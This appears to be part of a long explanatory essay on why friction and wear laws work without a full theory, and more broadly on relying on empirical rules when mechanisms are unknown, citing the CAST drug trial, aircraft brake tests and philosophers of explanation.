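Popova and Popov note that for many hard, rough, dry surfaces, the load or the size of the object has to change by several orders of magnitude to change the coefficient of friction by a factor of two. Other conditions, such as surface films, matter more. When copper slides on copper under a light load, thin oxide films keep the metals apart. A heavier load breaks the films and changes the coefficient, as DoITPoMS's *Friction* explains.

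Soft materials follow the laws of friction poorly. According to TU Berlin's *Elastomer Friction*, the friction of rubber-like materials is only very roughly proportional to load and also depends on speed and temperature. In *Static friction coefficient depends on the external pressure and block shape*, Iwashita, Matsukawa and Otsuki (2023) simulated a soft block on a rigid base. They assumed that Amontons' law held at every point of the interface, but the block as a whole still broke it. Its static friction coefficient fell when they pressed harder or made the block longer or wider, because part of the block's underside began to slip before the rest.

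The classical laws fail worst on atomically smooth surfaces. Han, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Observation of robust macroscale structural superlubricity*, made nearly perfect graphite squares up to 0.2 mm across and laid them on graphite with the two crystal lattices misaligned. When they raised the load on one 0.1 mm square from 1 millinewton to 0.5 newtons, friction barely changed and was about 5 micronewtons at the highest load. On some samples, friction fell slightly as the load rose. Friction also grew roughly as the contact area to the power 0.4, so neither classical law held.

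At the scale of single atoms, even the direction of load's effect on friction can vary. When Ravisankar et al. (2026) simulated a silicon tip sliding over sheets one molecule thick, friction did not consistently rise or fall as the load increased (*Atom-scale contributions to nanofriction response in transition metal dichalcogenides*).

### Contact at small peaks

It is odd that the apparent area makes no difference, since a larger surface would seem to offer more places to stick. Frank Bowden and David Tabor at Cambridge explained this from 1939 onwards. Even a polished surface has peaks that are large compared with molecules, and two solids touch only where their peaks meet. *Introduction to the discussion* sets out the argument. The pressure on these few spots is so high that the metal there flows and flattens until the spots are large enough to carry the load. The real area of contact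 is then

A = N / H

where H is the hardness, the pressure at which the material gives way under a point. A load of 100 newtons on a metal with a hardness of 1 gigapascal produces a real contact area of 0.1 square millimetres, whether the block is the size of a coin or a table. The spots stick together, and sliding has to shear them. If s is the force needed to shear a unit of real contact area, then

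F = sA = (s/H) N

so friction is proportional to the load, the apparent area drops out, and μ = s/H.

Machine parts rub over the same spots many thousands of times. The peaks on their surfaces cannot flatten permanently at every pass, so after a while they must mostly spring back. But the contact area of a single round, springy peak pressed against a flat surface grows only as the two-thirds power of the load, which would break Amontons' law.

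In 1966 James Greenwood and J. B. P. Williamson showed that the real area of contact can be proportional to load even on a surface with many peaks of different heights. Suppose the number of peaks taller than a height z falls off as e^(−z/η), where η is a constant. Lowering a flat surface by about 0.7η then doubles the number of peaks it touches. The older contacts grow, but the new ones start small, and with this distribution the average contact stays the same size and carries the same force. Doubling the load therefore doubles both the number of contacts and the real area. *An associated model of Coulomb friction* (2026) notes that measured heights usually follow a bell curve, for which this exponential describes only the tallest peaks.

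Real peaks also have smaller peaks on them, and those have smaller ones still. *Plastic smoothing of rough surfaces* (2026) objects that the radius of a peak, which Greenwood and Williamson's model requires, is ill-defined on such a surface. In 2001 Bo Persson published a theory that does without separate peaks and treats roughness at all scales together. It gives approximately

A = 2N / (h′E*)

where h′ is the typical slope of the roughness and E* the combined stiffness of the two solids. The real area is again proportional to the load.

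All three accounts lead to the same law, so measuring friction against load can't show which is right. Weber, Suhina and colleagues (2018), in *Molecular probes reveal deviations from Amontons' law in multi-asperity frictional contacts*, observed the contact itself by coating glass with molecules that glow when squeezed, pressing rough polystyrene spheres against it and photographing the glowing spots. Friction was proportional to the real area of contact, as Bowden and Tabor had supposed. But that area grew more slowly than the load, so the average pressure on the spots rose from about 100 megapascals at the lightest loads to 250 at the heaviest. The shear strength of the contacts was about 50 megapascals, so by μ = s/H, with the measured pressure in place of H, the coefficient must have fallen from about 0.5 to 0.2.

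The team then tried to calculate the contact area from a map of the sphere's roughness. A model of the Greenwood type gave an area five times too small, because it leaves out how each peak pushes down its neighbours. When the team included that effect and let the peaks flatten permanently, the area was still too small. The calculation matched the measurements only after the team assumed that the plastic hardens as it deforms, and chose one number to make the results fit.

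### Calculating a coefficient from the atoms up

None of this gives the coefficient for a new pair of materials, because the shear strength s of the junctions is not a property of either material alone. *A parameter-free mechanistic model of the adhesive wear process of rough surfaces* (Brink, Frérot and Molinari, 2020) uses a standard estimate in which a material's hardness is about 5.2 times its own shear strength. If the junctions were as strong in shear as the material itself, μ would be about 0.19 for every material. In practice, μ can exceed 1 for clean metals in a vacuum and fall below 0.1 for greasy ones. A film of oxide, water or skin oil a few molecules thick can greatly change the strength of the junctions.

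Simulations can now include some of that chemistry. Calculating the forces between atoms from quantum mechanics is so slow that earlier simulations covered only a few hundred atoms for some tens of picoseconds. Pedretti and Righi (2026), in *Development and application of a machine learning potential for diamond surfaces*, trained a neural network to reproduce those forces much faster. They used it to simulate diamond sliding over silicon nitride, a hard ceramic, with about 7,000 atoms in a patch 4 nanometres across. Bare diamond formed chemical bonds with the ceramic, and friction rose with the number of bonds until the ceramic began to shear. Fragments of water molecules on the diamond prevented many of these bonds, which helps explain why diamond slides easily in humid air and badly in a vacuum. But each run covered only 70 nanometres of sliding, and simulating a metre would take about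 14 million times as long.

In *Why ice is so slippery*, Bore, Persson and Sveinsson (2026) simulated a patch of glass sliding on ice to calculate the coefficient of friction. The simulated friction was far too high and rose with speed, whereas measured friction falls. For ice at −10 °C, their fitted formula gives a coefficient of about 0.2 at very low speed and 1.3 at one metre per second.

The simulated patch was too small to heat up as a real contact does, so the team put the simulation results into Persson's theory of frictional heating, published ten years earlier. At about 0.1 metres per second, rubbing warms the contact spots almost to the melting point. The liquid-like film on the ice becomes about ten times thicker and a hundred times less viscous, and friction drops. The combined model matched 55 measurements from four sources that the team had not used to fit it (R² = 0.88 on a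 logarithmic scale).

This is the closest anyone has come to deriving a coefficient for everyday objects, but it still rests on measurements. The team set the friction at very low speeds from an experiment and took the hardness of ice and the radius of the contact spots from earlier work. The result is fairly sensitive to that radius and holds only for ice on glass or similar rock. Metal conducts heat away faster, so a steel skate would need a new calculation, and the team did not cover snow or ski wax. Other researchers have argued that heating plays only a minor part, but the good match at speeds outside the fitted range is evidence against this for this pair of materials.

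Even a perfect theory would need a very detailed description of the surfaces. Li, Gumbsch and Greiner (2025), in *Predicting Friction under Vastly Different Lubrication Scenarios*, rubbed steel pins on steel discs that were flat to within 2 micrometres. On one disc, a rise of about 1 micrometre along the 132 mm track coincided with friction up to 300 percent higher. They could predict fairly well where on the track friction would peak from the height and curvature of the surface and the tilt of the disc, but they did not predict the coefficient. They also cite differences of up to 20 percent between laboratories that ran the same strictly controlled test, and up to 13 percent within one laboratory.

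### Archard's law of wear

Wear has a similar law with an even less predictable constant. In 1953 the British engineer John Archard proposed that the volume of material lost is

V = K F s / H

where F is now the load, s the sliding distance and H the hardness of the softer surface. K, the wear coefficient, has no units.

The law follows from assuming that the surfaces touch only at their peaks. The real contact area is F/H, and each contact spot lasts for a sliding distance about equal to its own width before a new one replaces it. If every spot shed a particle of its own size, the volume lost would be roughly the real area times the sliding distance. Almost all spots separate without damage, and Archard took K to be the probability that a spot sheds a particle.

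Suppose a load F of 100 newtons slides a distance s of 1,000 metres over a surface with a hardness H of 1 gigapascal. F s / H is then 0.0001 cubic metres, or 100,000 cubic millimetres. The surface loses 10 cubic millimetres if K is 0.0001, and 0.1 cubic millimetres if K is 0.000001.

Measured values of the wear coefficient, K, vary by several orders of magnitude. *Rubber Wear* (2025) gives a range from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻¹, and *Size Dependence of Nanoscale Wear of Silicon Carbide* (2017) gives 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻². A slide that removes 10 cubic centimetres of material when K is 10⁻¹ would remove a thousandth of a cubic millimetre when K is 10⁻⁸. An engineer who knows the load, distance and hardness exactly but has to guess K therefore knows almost nothing about how long the part will last.

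K can also change for a single pair of materials. *Adhesive wear and interaction of tangentially loaded micro-contacts* (2019) notes that it usually varies over time and can shift abruptly at a different load or distance. In *Understanding and formalization of the fretting-wear behavior of a cobalt-based alloy* (2021), debris on a hot cobalt alloy packed into a smooth glaze, and wear then nearly stopped. Archard's law predicts a steady loss, so the researchers had to stop counting wear once the glaze formed. Greater hardness may not always reduce wear. A model in *Sliding wear* (2024) predicts that glass rubbing on sandpaper would wear less if it were much softer, because the stresses would be too low to break off particles.

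Brink and colleagues tried to calculate wear without any fitted constant. In their model, a junction above a critical size breaks off as a particle, while a smaller one only deforms. The critical size depends on the material's toughness, stiffness and strength. A first version, based on a single snapshot of the contact, wrongly predicted that harder materials wear faster. When they instead simulated sliding step by step, wear was faster at first and then settled to a steady rate. This version agreed only qualitatively with the one experiment documented in enough detail for a comparison.

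### How engineers keep brakes and bearings safe

Engineers test the actual pair of materials under the loads, speeds and temperatures they expect. Handbook coefficients help them choose candidates, but the actual coefficient can change with the pad compound or humidity.

New parts also go through running-in, a period of gentle use in which the highest peaks wear down and the surfaces settle against each other. Brink and colleagues reproduced this period in their model but found no way to predict its length, so engineers have to measure it by testing too.

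After running-in, wear usually grows in proportion to distance, which makes inspection and replacement easy to plan. If a brake pad has lost 2 mm in 20,000 km and has 5 mm left before its limit, it should last about another 50,000 km of similar driving. A mechanic can estimate this from two thickness measurements without knowing the wear coefficient K.

Aircraft makers must show that the brakes can stop a fully loaded aircraft when the pilot abandons a take-off at the last moment. The pilot can still stop below a speed called V1, and the runway must be long enough to accelerate to V1 and then brake to a halt. Until 1998, the US rules for this distance did not account for brake wear, which typically lengthens the stopping distance. The US aviation regulator's *Improved Standards for Determining Rejected Takeoff and Landing Performance* (FAA, 1998) required manufacturers to base stopping distances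 on brakes worn to the limit at which airlines must overhaul them. It also required a margin equal to two seconds of travel at V1, about 150 metres at 150 knots. The rule did not cover aircraft already in service or new aircraft built to already approved designs.

According to the rule text on Pilotfriend, the manufacturer must test the most energetic stop in a real aircraft whose brakes have no more than 10 percent of their permitted wear remaining. Air Data News' *Boeing 777-9 completes maximum brake energy test at Edwards Air Force Base* describes one such test, in which pilots accelerated the aircraft to about 190 knots at its maximum take-off weight of about 350 tonnes, then stopped it with worn brakes and no reverse thrust. At that speed, the aircraft had about 1.7 gigajoules of kinetic energy, nearly all of which became heat in the brakes.

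Manufacturers also test each wheel, brake and tyre assembly on a dynamometer, a machine that spins the wheel up and measures how the brake stops it. The FAA (2024) requires the assembly to absorb the energy of an abandoned take-off at every stage of wear, with an average deceleration of at least 6 feet per second per second. The FAA's *Revision of Braking Systems* proposed adding a dynamometer test with new brakes, so that manufacturers would test both ends of the wear range.

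A manufacturer can pass these tests without calculating a friction coefficient from the behavior of atoms. But the results apply only to the design tested, so a manufacturer that changes the brake material cannot rely on them.

### Whether friction now counts as explained

Contact theory also indicates where Amontons' law should fail. If friction grows with load only because the real contact area grows, it should stop growing once the surfaces touch everywhere. Han and colleagues explain their graphite results this way, since their surfaces were in nearly complete contact from the start. *Adhesion-controlled sliding and the Stribeck curve in hydrophobic soft contacts* (2026) describes how adhesion can pull smooth, soft surfaces into much fuller contact than the load alone would, so the law should be unreliable for them as well.

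*Normal contact of metainterfaces* (2026) discusses surfaces whose peaks engineers arrange so that friction changes with load in a chosen way. Friction on these surfaces is proportional to the real area of contact, so the design problem reduces to using contact theory to calculate how that area grows with load. The theory does not give the friction per unit of real area, which still depends on the materials.

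Theory explains why friction is proportional to load, at least for rough, hard surfaces, but it generally does not explain the value of the coefficient. The logarithmic law for turbulent flow near a wall also needs measured constants, but the same constants apply to every smooth pipe. Friction and wear need new measurements for each pair of materials, and sometimes when the weather changes.

A full explanatory theory would let an engineer calculate the friction between two materials that nobody has yet rubbed together. The calculation for ice on glass suggests this is possible in principle for a simple, well-studied pair. Nobody has done it for a brake pad, which may contain a dozen or more ingredients and whose surface changes every time it heats up.

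## What a predictive rule gives when the mechanism is unknown

A predictive rule is an empirical law or correlation that gives an outcome in advance. Brake manufacturers rely on one when they test every new pad, because nobody can calculate its friction. Anaesthetists rely on one when they set the concentration of sevoflurane from its measured minimum alveolar concentration (MAC), without knowing how the gas makes people unconscious. Both usually get the outcome they expect, but relying on such rules has gone badly for others.

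### Four combinations of mechanism and rule

People can know a mechanism without having a predictive rule, or the other way round.

| | Rule known | Rule unknown |
|---|---|---|
| **Mechanism known** | Whether shrinking a goitre will ease breathing | When an earthquake will strike |
| **Mechanism unknown** | How much anaesthetic keeps a patient still | Which patients lithium will help |

A goitre is a swollen thyroid gland, and a large one can press on the windpipe. *Exposing the Vanities—and a Qualified Defense—of Mechanistic Reasoning* (Howick, 2011) presents radiotherapy for goitre as a case where doctors knew enough without a further trial. Radiotherapy shrinks the gland, earlier studies had found it generally safe, and a wider airway lets more air through. Researchers ran a trial anyway, and breathing improved as expected.

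Geologists have understood the basic cause of earthquakes since they studied the San Francisco earthquake of 1906. Friction locks the fault between two moving blocks of the earth's crust, and strain builds up until the fault slips. Geologists still can't predict when a fault will slip. Near Parkfield in California, earthquakes of about magnitude 6 struck in 1857, 1881, 1901, 1922, 1934 and 1966, on average 22 years apart. In 1985 seismologists predicted that the next one would come around 1988, and almost certainly before 1993, but it didn't come until September 2004.

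For safe use, lacking a predictive rule is usually worse than lacking a mechanism. An anaesthetist can protect a patient without knowing how the anaesthetic works, while someone in Parkfield who understood faults perfectly still wouldn't know when an earthquake was coming. But people can tolerate a good deal of ignorance if they have a rule for the harm. Engineers can do without the date of an earthquake because they know roughly how often earthquakes of each size occur in a region and how strongly the ground shakes, and a strong enough building protects people whenever the earthquake comes. Doctors cannot predict whom lithium will help, but they can limit the risk of poisoning because they can predict and measure its level in the blood.

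### Cartwright and Woodward on laws and explanation

The philosopher Nancy Cartwright argued in *How the Laws of Physics Lie* (1983) that phenomenological laws describe the world better than fundamental ones. Newton's law of gravitation gives the force between two masses, but if they also carry electric charge, the total force is different. The law therefore describes their motion only when nothing else acts on them, which is rare. To apply a fundamental law to a real machine, physicists add approximations and corrections that the law doesn't dictate, and the corrected formula often fits better than a strict derivation would. In Cartwright's view, fundamental laws explain a lot because they cover many cases, and that same breadth keeps them from being strictly true of any one case.

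Cartwright's critics answered that gravity contributes its share of the force whether or not the bodies carry charge, so the law of gravitation is true of that share. Pipe flow gives some support to both sides. Engineers rely on Colebrook's fitted equation, as she would expect, but the Navier-Stokes equations hold for the same pipe, and a large enough computer can calculate the friction from them. Fitted laws also fail outside a certain range, as Blasius's formula does at high Reynolds numbers. An engineer should trust the fitted law inside its operating range and the fundamental one outside it, if it can be solved there.

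James Woodward argues in *Making Things Happen* (2003) that explaining an outcome means knowing how it would have changed if someone had intervened on its cause. A falling barometer predicts a storm but doesn't explain it, because pushing the needle back up wouldn't prevent the storm. On this view, a regularity explains an outcome, even if the mechanism is unknown, as long as it still holds when someone changes the supposed cause without affecting the outcome by any other route.

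By Woodward's standard, the dosing rule for electroconvulsive therapy is a shallow explanation. Researchers varied the charge and saw how many patients recovered, so they know what a higher charge does. An explanatory theory would also have let them predict the effect of a shorter pulse, which they could not do. Even so, a rule learned by intervening is much safer to act on than one learned by observation. Heart doctors in the 1980s acted on a rule learned by observation as if it had been learned by intervening.

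### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

A heart attack scars the heart muscle and can disturb the electrical signals that coordinate its beat. Many survivors have ventricular extra beats, in which one of the main pumping chambers contracts too early. Those with frequent extra beats are more likely to die suddenly. Cardiologists plausibly attributed these deaths to extra beats setting off ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic twitching that stops the circulation. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppress extra beats very well by blocking the sodium channels that heart cells use to fire. Doctors prescribed them widely, believing they would prevent deaths.

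Nobody had shown that the drugs prevented deaths. A pilot study described by Washington University in St. Louis began recruiting in 1983. Researchers randomly assigned 502 patients to one of four drugs or a placebo and followed each for a year. Each group had about 100 patients, so they could expect only three or four deaths per group at the death rate later seen on placebo in the full trial, too few to detect even a doubling.

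The full Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) started in June 1987 at 27 centres, according to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*. The American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010) lists the entry criteria: a heart attack between six days and two years earlier, and at least six extra beats an hour on a portable recorder. The patients' average age was 61, and few had noticeable symptoms from the extra beats.

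The researchers first gave 2,309 patients encainide, flecainide or moricizine to see whether the drug suppressed the extra beats. It did in 1,727, or 75 percent, and only these patients went on to CAST's randomised comparison with a placebo. By the reasoning of the time, the drugs were already working for them.

In April 1989, after an average of ten months, the researchers stopped giving encainide and flecainide because too many patients were dying. The *Preliminary report* (1989) gives the first figures, and NEJM Journal Watch (1991) summarises the final count.

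| Outcome | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmic death or cardiac arrest (1989) | 33 of 730 (4.5%) | 9 of 725 (1.2%) |
| Death from any cause (1989) | 56 of 730 (7.7%) | 22 of 725 (3.0%) |
| Death from any cause (final) | 63 of 755 (8.3%) | 26 of 743 (3.5%) |

In the first analysis, patients on the drugs were 2.5 times as likely to die (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5). The final figures amount to one extra death for about every 21 patients treated for ten months. Pratt and Moye, in *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial*, found the result especially surprising because these patients' initial risk of dying from an arrhythmia was only moderate.

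The researchers continued with moricizine alone. In the first two weeks of treatment, 17 of 665 patients on it died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 of 660 patients on placebo or no treatment. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* explains that they stopped this trial early too, because of those early deaths and because a long-term benefit had become very unlikely.

The drugs suppressed extra beats, and patients with more extra beats died more often. But no one had shown that suppressing the beats with these drugs made patients live longer. CAST showed that it did not, but the trial did not settle whether extra beats kill. The drugs also slow electrical signals through the whole heart and weaken its pumping, so they were not a clean intervention in Woodward's sense. The beats may be a harmless sign of scarring, like the barometer's needle, or a real danger that the drugs replaced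 with a bigger one.

Researchers still disagreed about the cause of the harm decades later. *Ischemia-Related Subcellular Redistribution of Sodium Channels* calls it controversial whether the drugs killed by provoking arrhythmias or by weakening the heartbeat. The final count is consistent with both explanations. Arrhythmias killed 43 patients on the drugs and 16 on placebo, while other heart problems, mostly new heart attacks with circulatory collapse, killed 17 on the drugs and 5 on placebo.

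Genetic evidence now suggests that the effect of sodium channel blockers depends heavily on the condition of the heart. In *Leveraging a Genetic Proxy*, Wanner, Krafft and colleagues (2025) studied a gene variant, carried by about 1 percent of Finns, that acts like a mild sodium channel blocker taken from birth. Overall, carriers were about a third less likely to die of an arrhythmia. But in the first years after a heart attack, their risk of death from any cause was 2.3 times that of other patients, close to the figure in CAST. The excess risk faded over the following 10 to 15 years. The finding rests on only 307 carriers who had had a heart attack. The match with CAST is also imperfect, because over the whole period these carriers died of arrhythmia no more often than other patients. If the finding holds up, someone who knew precisely how sodium channel blockers affect a healthy heart would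 still have predicted the wrong result for a recently damaged one.

### Does medicine need evidence of a mechanism?

In 2007 the philosophers Federica Russo and Jon Williamson proposed that to establish a cause in medicine, researchers need evidence both that the outcome depends statistically on the supposed cause and that some mechanism links the two. Without evidence of a mechanism, they argued, a correlation may well be spurious, like the one between storks and births. They pointed out that doctors rejected Ignaz Semmelweis's finding that disinfecting hands prevented childbed fever until germ theory explained it, and that many doubted that smoking caused lung cancer until researchers found out how it did.

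Howick thinks these stories support the opposite conclusion, because mothers and smokers died while doctors waited for a mechanism. He adds that medicine accepted aspirin, general anaesthesia and deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease without a known mechanism. He also considers reasoning from mechanisms unreliable, partly because researchers seldom know all the relevant ones and drugs can act in contradictory ways. A 2006 review listed 67 drugs that sometimes worsen the condition they are meant to treat.

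Hormone replacement therapy is Howick's most awkward case for Russo and Williamson, because it seemed to have both statistical and mechanistic evidence. In one study of about 6,000 women, those who took oestrogen after the menopause had lower mortality. Oestrogen also appeared to improve blood fats and widen blood vessels, which suggested a mechanism. A large randomised trial in 2002 then found more heart disease and strokes among women taking hormones. The earlier researchers had noticed that women who did not take hormones were also more likely to be murdered. Oestrogen could not plausibly explain that difference, so the two groups must have differed in other ways. Some doctors still think the treatment protects the heart in women under 60.

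Williamson replies that the thesis requires only evidence that some mechanism exists, not knowledge of its details. Several large, well-run trials that agree can provide that evidence by ruling out chance and bias, so anaesthesia is not a counterexample. Howick finds this reply circular, and it does mean the thesis adds little where good trials exist. The thesis adds more where trials are impossible. In 2002 the World Health Organization's cancer agency had only limited evidence from people that aristolochic acid, found in some herbal remedies, causes cancer. When the agency reviewed the substance again some years later, the human evidence had barely changed, but the evidence on the mechanism had become strong, and the agency classed it as a carcinogen.

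A 2001 trial is a harder test for the view that trials are enough. Leonard Leibovici took 3,393 patients who had been in hospital between 1990 and 1996, and in 2000 had someone pray for a randomly chosen half of them. Those patients' fevers and hospital stays, which had ended years before the prayer, were significantly shorter than the other half's. Howick would dismiss the result on statistical grounds alone, because the effects were tiny, deaths did not fall, and it is unclear whether Leibovici chose those outcomes in advance. Those are good reasons, but few readers would have looked so hard for them if the treatment had been a pill.

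Both sides cite CAST in their support. Howick takes it to show how an incomplete mechanism can mislead doctors. *Against Evidential Pluralism in Pharmaceutical Regulation* (Sung and Holman 2023) reports his opponents' view that doctors paid too little attention to the mechanism, since they had little reason to treat extra beats as a stand-in for deaths. Bennett Holman himself blames the drug companies. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* (Leefmann 2021) recounts how the companies and the FDA organised a conference on whether new drugs should have to prevent deaths or merely extra beats. The cardiologist who led it had company support, most speakers favoured the extra-beats test, which was cheaper, and the FDA accepted it although several of its own staff had doubts. Even Bernard Lown, who had promoted the theory that extra beats trigger sudden death, had warned that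 only a minority of patients needed treatment.

These accounts are compatible. The mechanism had a gap, some cardiologists knew about it, and money made it easier to ignore. Whichever account is right, a trial that counted deaths, run before the drugs went on sale, would have revealed the harm.

Sung and Holman suggest that philosophers should judge cases before the outcome is known, and they use aducanumab, Biogen's Alzheimer's drug, as an example. The FDA approved it in June 2021 because it cleared amyloid protein deposits from the brain. One of its two large trials suggested that the high dose slowed decline, but the other did not, and none of the FDA's outside advisers recommended approval. Sung and Holman expected that the drug would eventually have to come off the market. Biogen gave it up in 2024, citing business reasons, before finishing a trial that might have shown whether the drug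 worked. Two later drugs that also clear amyloid have modestly slowed decline in large trials, which supports the mechanism but doesn't show that aducanumab works.

### When users leave the operating range

A rule fitted to measurements doesn't show how the result depends on conditions that stayed constant during those measurements, so users may apply it outside the range where it works without noticing. Benoxaprofen, an arthritis drug of the early 1980s, worked well in trials with patients aged 18 to 65 but killed some elderly patients in ordinary practice. The Space Shuttle's pitch-up on re-entry also surprised NASA, because the air in the wind tunnels had never been as hot as the air during re-entry.

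Knowing part of a mechanism can help predict harm. Elderly people clear benoxaprofen much more slowly than younger people, so a doctor who knew that would have expected trouble at the standard dose, even without knowing how the drug eases arthritis.

But Howick, Glasziou and Aronson (2013), in *Problems with using mechanisms to solve the problem of extrapolation*, doubt that knowing a treatment's mechanism can reliably show whether it will work the same way in a new group of patients. They discuss a puzzle from the philosopher Daniel Steel. To make that judgment, doctors need to know how the treatment works in the new group, but if they knew that, they would not need the original study. Steel proposes comparing only the stages of the mechanism at which the two groups are likely to differ, such as clearance by the kidneys when an old person starts lithium. Howick and colleagues object that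 the groups may differ at a stage nobody suspects.

A nutrition programme in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu gave extra food to young children and mothers and taught the mothers about feeding. Severe malnutrition among the children fell by a third to a half. A similar programme in Bangladesh achieved almost nothing, though children's bodies use food in the same way in both places. In Bangladesh, families often gave the extra food to other members or cut the child's ordinary meals. The mothers taught by the programme often did not control the food, because men did the shopping and, in some households, the mother-in-law ran the kitchen. Someone who knew how rural households divided their food might have foreseen this problem, which even a perfect account of digestion would not have revealed.

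### Intellectual debt and the number of possible interactions

In *Intellectual Debt* (2022), the Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain compares using an unexplained answer to borrowing, because people get the benefit at once and owe the explanation. Aspirin went into use in the 1890s, and Zittrain dates its explanation to 1995, although John Vane had explained part of it in 1971 by showing that aspirin blocks the production of prostaglandins. Zittrain doesn't think such borrowing is always wrong, and says only a pedant would refuse a life-saving drug for lack of a mechanism. He worries that machine learning produces unexplained answers in many fields at once.

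Zittrain's first worry is that nobody can tell how an unexplained system will behave in unusual situations, particularly ones that an attacker designs. In 2017 students at MIT changed a photograph of a cat so slightly that people saw no difference, and Google's image classifier labelled it guacamole. His second worry is that unexplained systems will affect each other. His third is that companies hold most of the data and are content with answers alone, so research may move away from explanation and leave many systems unexplained.

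Zittrain illustrates the second worry with two booksellers on Amazon in 2011. One seller's program priced a biology book at 0.9983 times the rival's price, and the rival's program priced it at 1.27059 times the first seller's. Each round therefore raised the price by about 27 percent, so a book that started at $50 would pass $1.7 million after 44 rounds, roughly the price a biologist found. The example fits Zittrain's argument badly, though, because each seller could fully explain their own pricing rule. They went wrong because neither had considered how the two rules would interact.

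Zittrain also claims that as unexplained drugs multiply, the number of tests needed to find harmful interactions must grow exponentially. With n treatments, the number of pairs is

n(n − 1) / 2

so 100 treatments make 4,950 pairs and 200 make 19,900. Doubling the number of treatments roughly quadruples the number of pairs, which is fast but not exponential. Growth is exponential only if people test every possible combination. For 100 treatments there are about 10³⁰ of those, and patients will never take most of them. But even the pairs are too many for trials. By the 3/n rule, it takes 3,000 patients without a bad outcome to show that a harm occurs in fewer than about 1 in 1,000, so checking all 4,950 pairs separately would require nearly 15 million patients.

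Pharmacologists avoid testing most pairs of drugs for interactions because they know how drugs leave the body, even when they don't know how the drugs help. Suppose there are ten main routes, such as particular liver enzymes and the kidneys. Testing each of 100 drugs against each route takes 1,000 laboratory tests, and any two drugs that compete for the same route may interact. For 1,000 drugs, this method takes 10,000 tests, while testing every pair once would take 499,500.

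An empirical law can also reduce the number of tests. Since doses of inhaled anaesthetics roughly add up, measuring MAC for ten of them can replace testing all 45 pairs. Doctors can also foresee that two drugs which each slow breathing will be dangerous together, whatever the mechanism. Ignorance does make interactions harder to foresee, as Zittrain says, but the number of tests grows more slowly than he claims, and a little knowledge of this kind makes most of them unnecessary. Drugs can still interact through routes nobody has thought to test.

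Older treatments give less support to the third worry. Researchers have spent decades studying how lithium and electroconvulsive therapy work, although doctors could have managed without the answers. But anyone can buy lithium and study it. Zittrain proposes that companies deposit important data sets and algorithms where academics can examine them, and keep a public record of where people rely on unexplained answers.

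### Do techniques without a theory stop improving?

The economic historian Joel Mokyr, who shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics, calls knowledge of why a technique works its epistemic base. In *The Gifts of Athena* (2002), he argues that when this base is narrow, people can use the technique but can improve it only by luck or trial and error, and they usually run out of improvements before long. In his account, this is why inventions before about 1800 brought short bursts of progress, while the growth of science later made progress last.

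Nicolas Appert, a French confectioner, found around 1800 that food kept for months if he sealed it in jars and boiled them. Canners did not know that bacteria caused spoilage, so they overcooked the food, and some of it went bad anyway. In the 1890s Samuel Prescott and William Underwood found the heat-resistant bacteria responsible and worked out how long and at what temperature the cans had to be heated. Edward Jenner introduced vaccination against smallpox in 1796, but the next vaccine for people, Louis Pasteur's against rabies, came only in 1885, after the germ theory of disease. Pasteur had never seen the rabies virus and could not explain immunity, so a fairly modest gain in understanding was enough to produce a new vaccine.

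Steam engines are evidence against Mokyr's argument. Between the 1810s and the 1840s, before physicists worked out the laws of thermodynamics, engineers in Cornwall roughly tripled the water that an average mine engine could pump with a given quantity of coal. They published each engine's performance every month and copied whatever worked. Durand and Lesley improved the choice of propellers in much the same way. Anaesthetists replaced ether with safer gases, and psychiatrists learned to reduce the memory loss from electroconvulsive therapy, though neither treatment had an agreed mechanism.

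Lithium treatment has improved far less. Doctors now use lower blood levels and watch the kidneys, but they still give the same salt that Cade gave in 1948, and no drug designed from its supposed mechanism has replaced it. One reason may be that nobody can patent an old salt. Another is that trials are slow. A Cornish engineer could judge a change within a month from the coal bill, while a psychiatrist may need two years to learn whether a drug prevents episodes, and some patients will relapse in the meantime. Mokyr's argument seems right for techniques like this one, where each attempt is slow or dangerous and a theory would spare people most of the attempts, but it is much weaker where testing is quick and cheap.

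## Conditions under which these practices stayed safe

Cornish engineers could improve an engine they did not fully understand because a bad change did little more than burn some extra coal. Much of the safety of lithium, anaesthesia and the other practices also comes from conditions like this. The table roughly rates all six practices, as doctors and engineers in rich countries now carry them out, against eight such conditions.

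| Condition | ECT | Lithium | Paracetamol | Anaesthesia | Turbulent flow | Friction and wear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The thing used stays the same | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |
| Exposure can be measured | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes, for gases | Yes | Yes |
| A rule holds within a known range | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Failure shows quickly | Partly | Partly | No | Yes | Partly | Partly |
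| Each failure is limited and separate | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Use can be stopped or reversed | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Understood science covers the main danger | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Someone records harm and can change practice | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A rule based on measurement is reliable only under conditions like those of the original measurements, and those conditions are easier to maintain when the thing being used doesn't change. Lithium carbonate, for example, is the same substance in every tablet. Aircraft brakes, however, wear a little with every stop, and until 1998 US rules let manufacturers calculate the distance needed for an abandoned take-off without allowing for this wear.

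People also have to know how much they are using. Cade did not measure the lithium in his patients' blood, and the first of them died of poisoning. ECT only partly meets this condition because the skull and scalp keep an unknown share of the charge from reaching the brain. People also need to know the limits of a rule. A dose that worked well in bilateral ECT failed most patients when researchers tried it with ultrabrief pulses.

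When a rule fails, the damage depends partly on how soon someone notices. An anaesthetist can see a patient's blood oxygen falling in time to act, but paracetamol had been on sale in Britain for ten years before doctors reported the first deaths from its slow damage to the liver. The damage also depends on how far a mistake spreads. Too much lithium harms one patient, but when Lockheed's engineers misjudged where the shock wave would form on the C-141's wing, the error affected every aircraft of that design. Stopping helps only if the harm goes away. A patient can stop ECT after any session, but some patients have never recovered the memories they lost.

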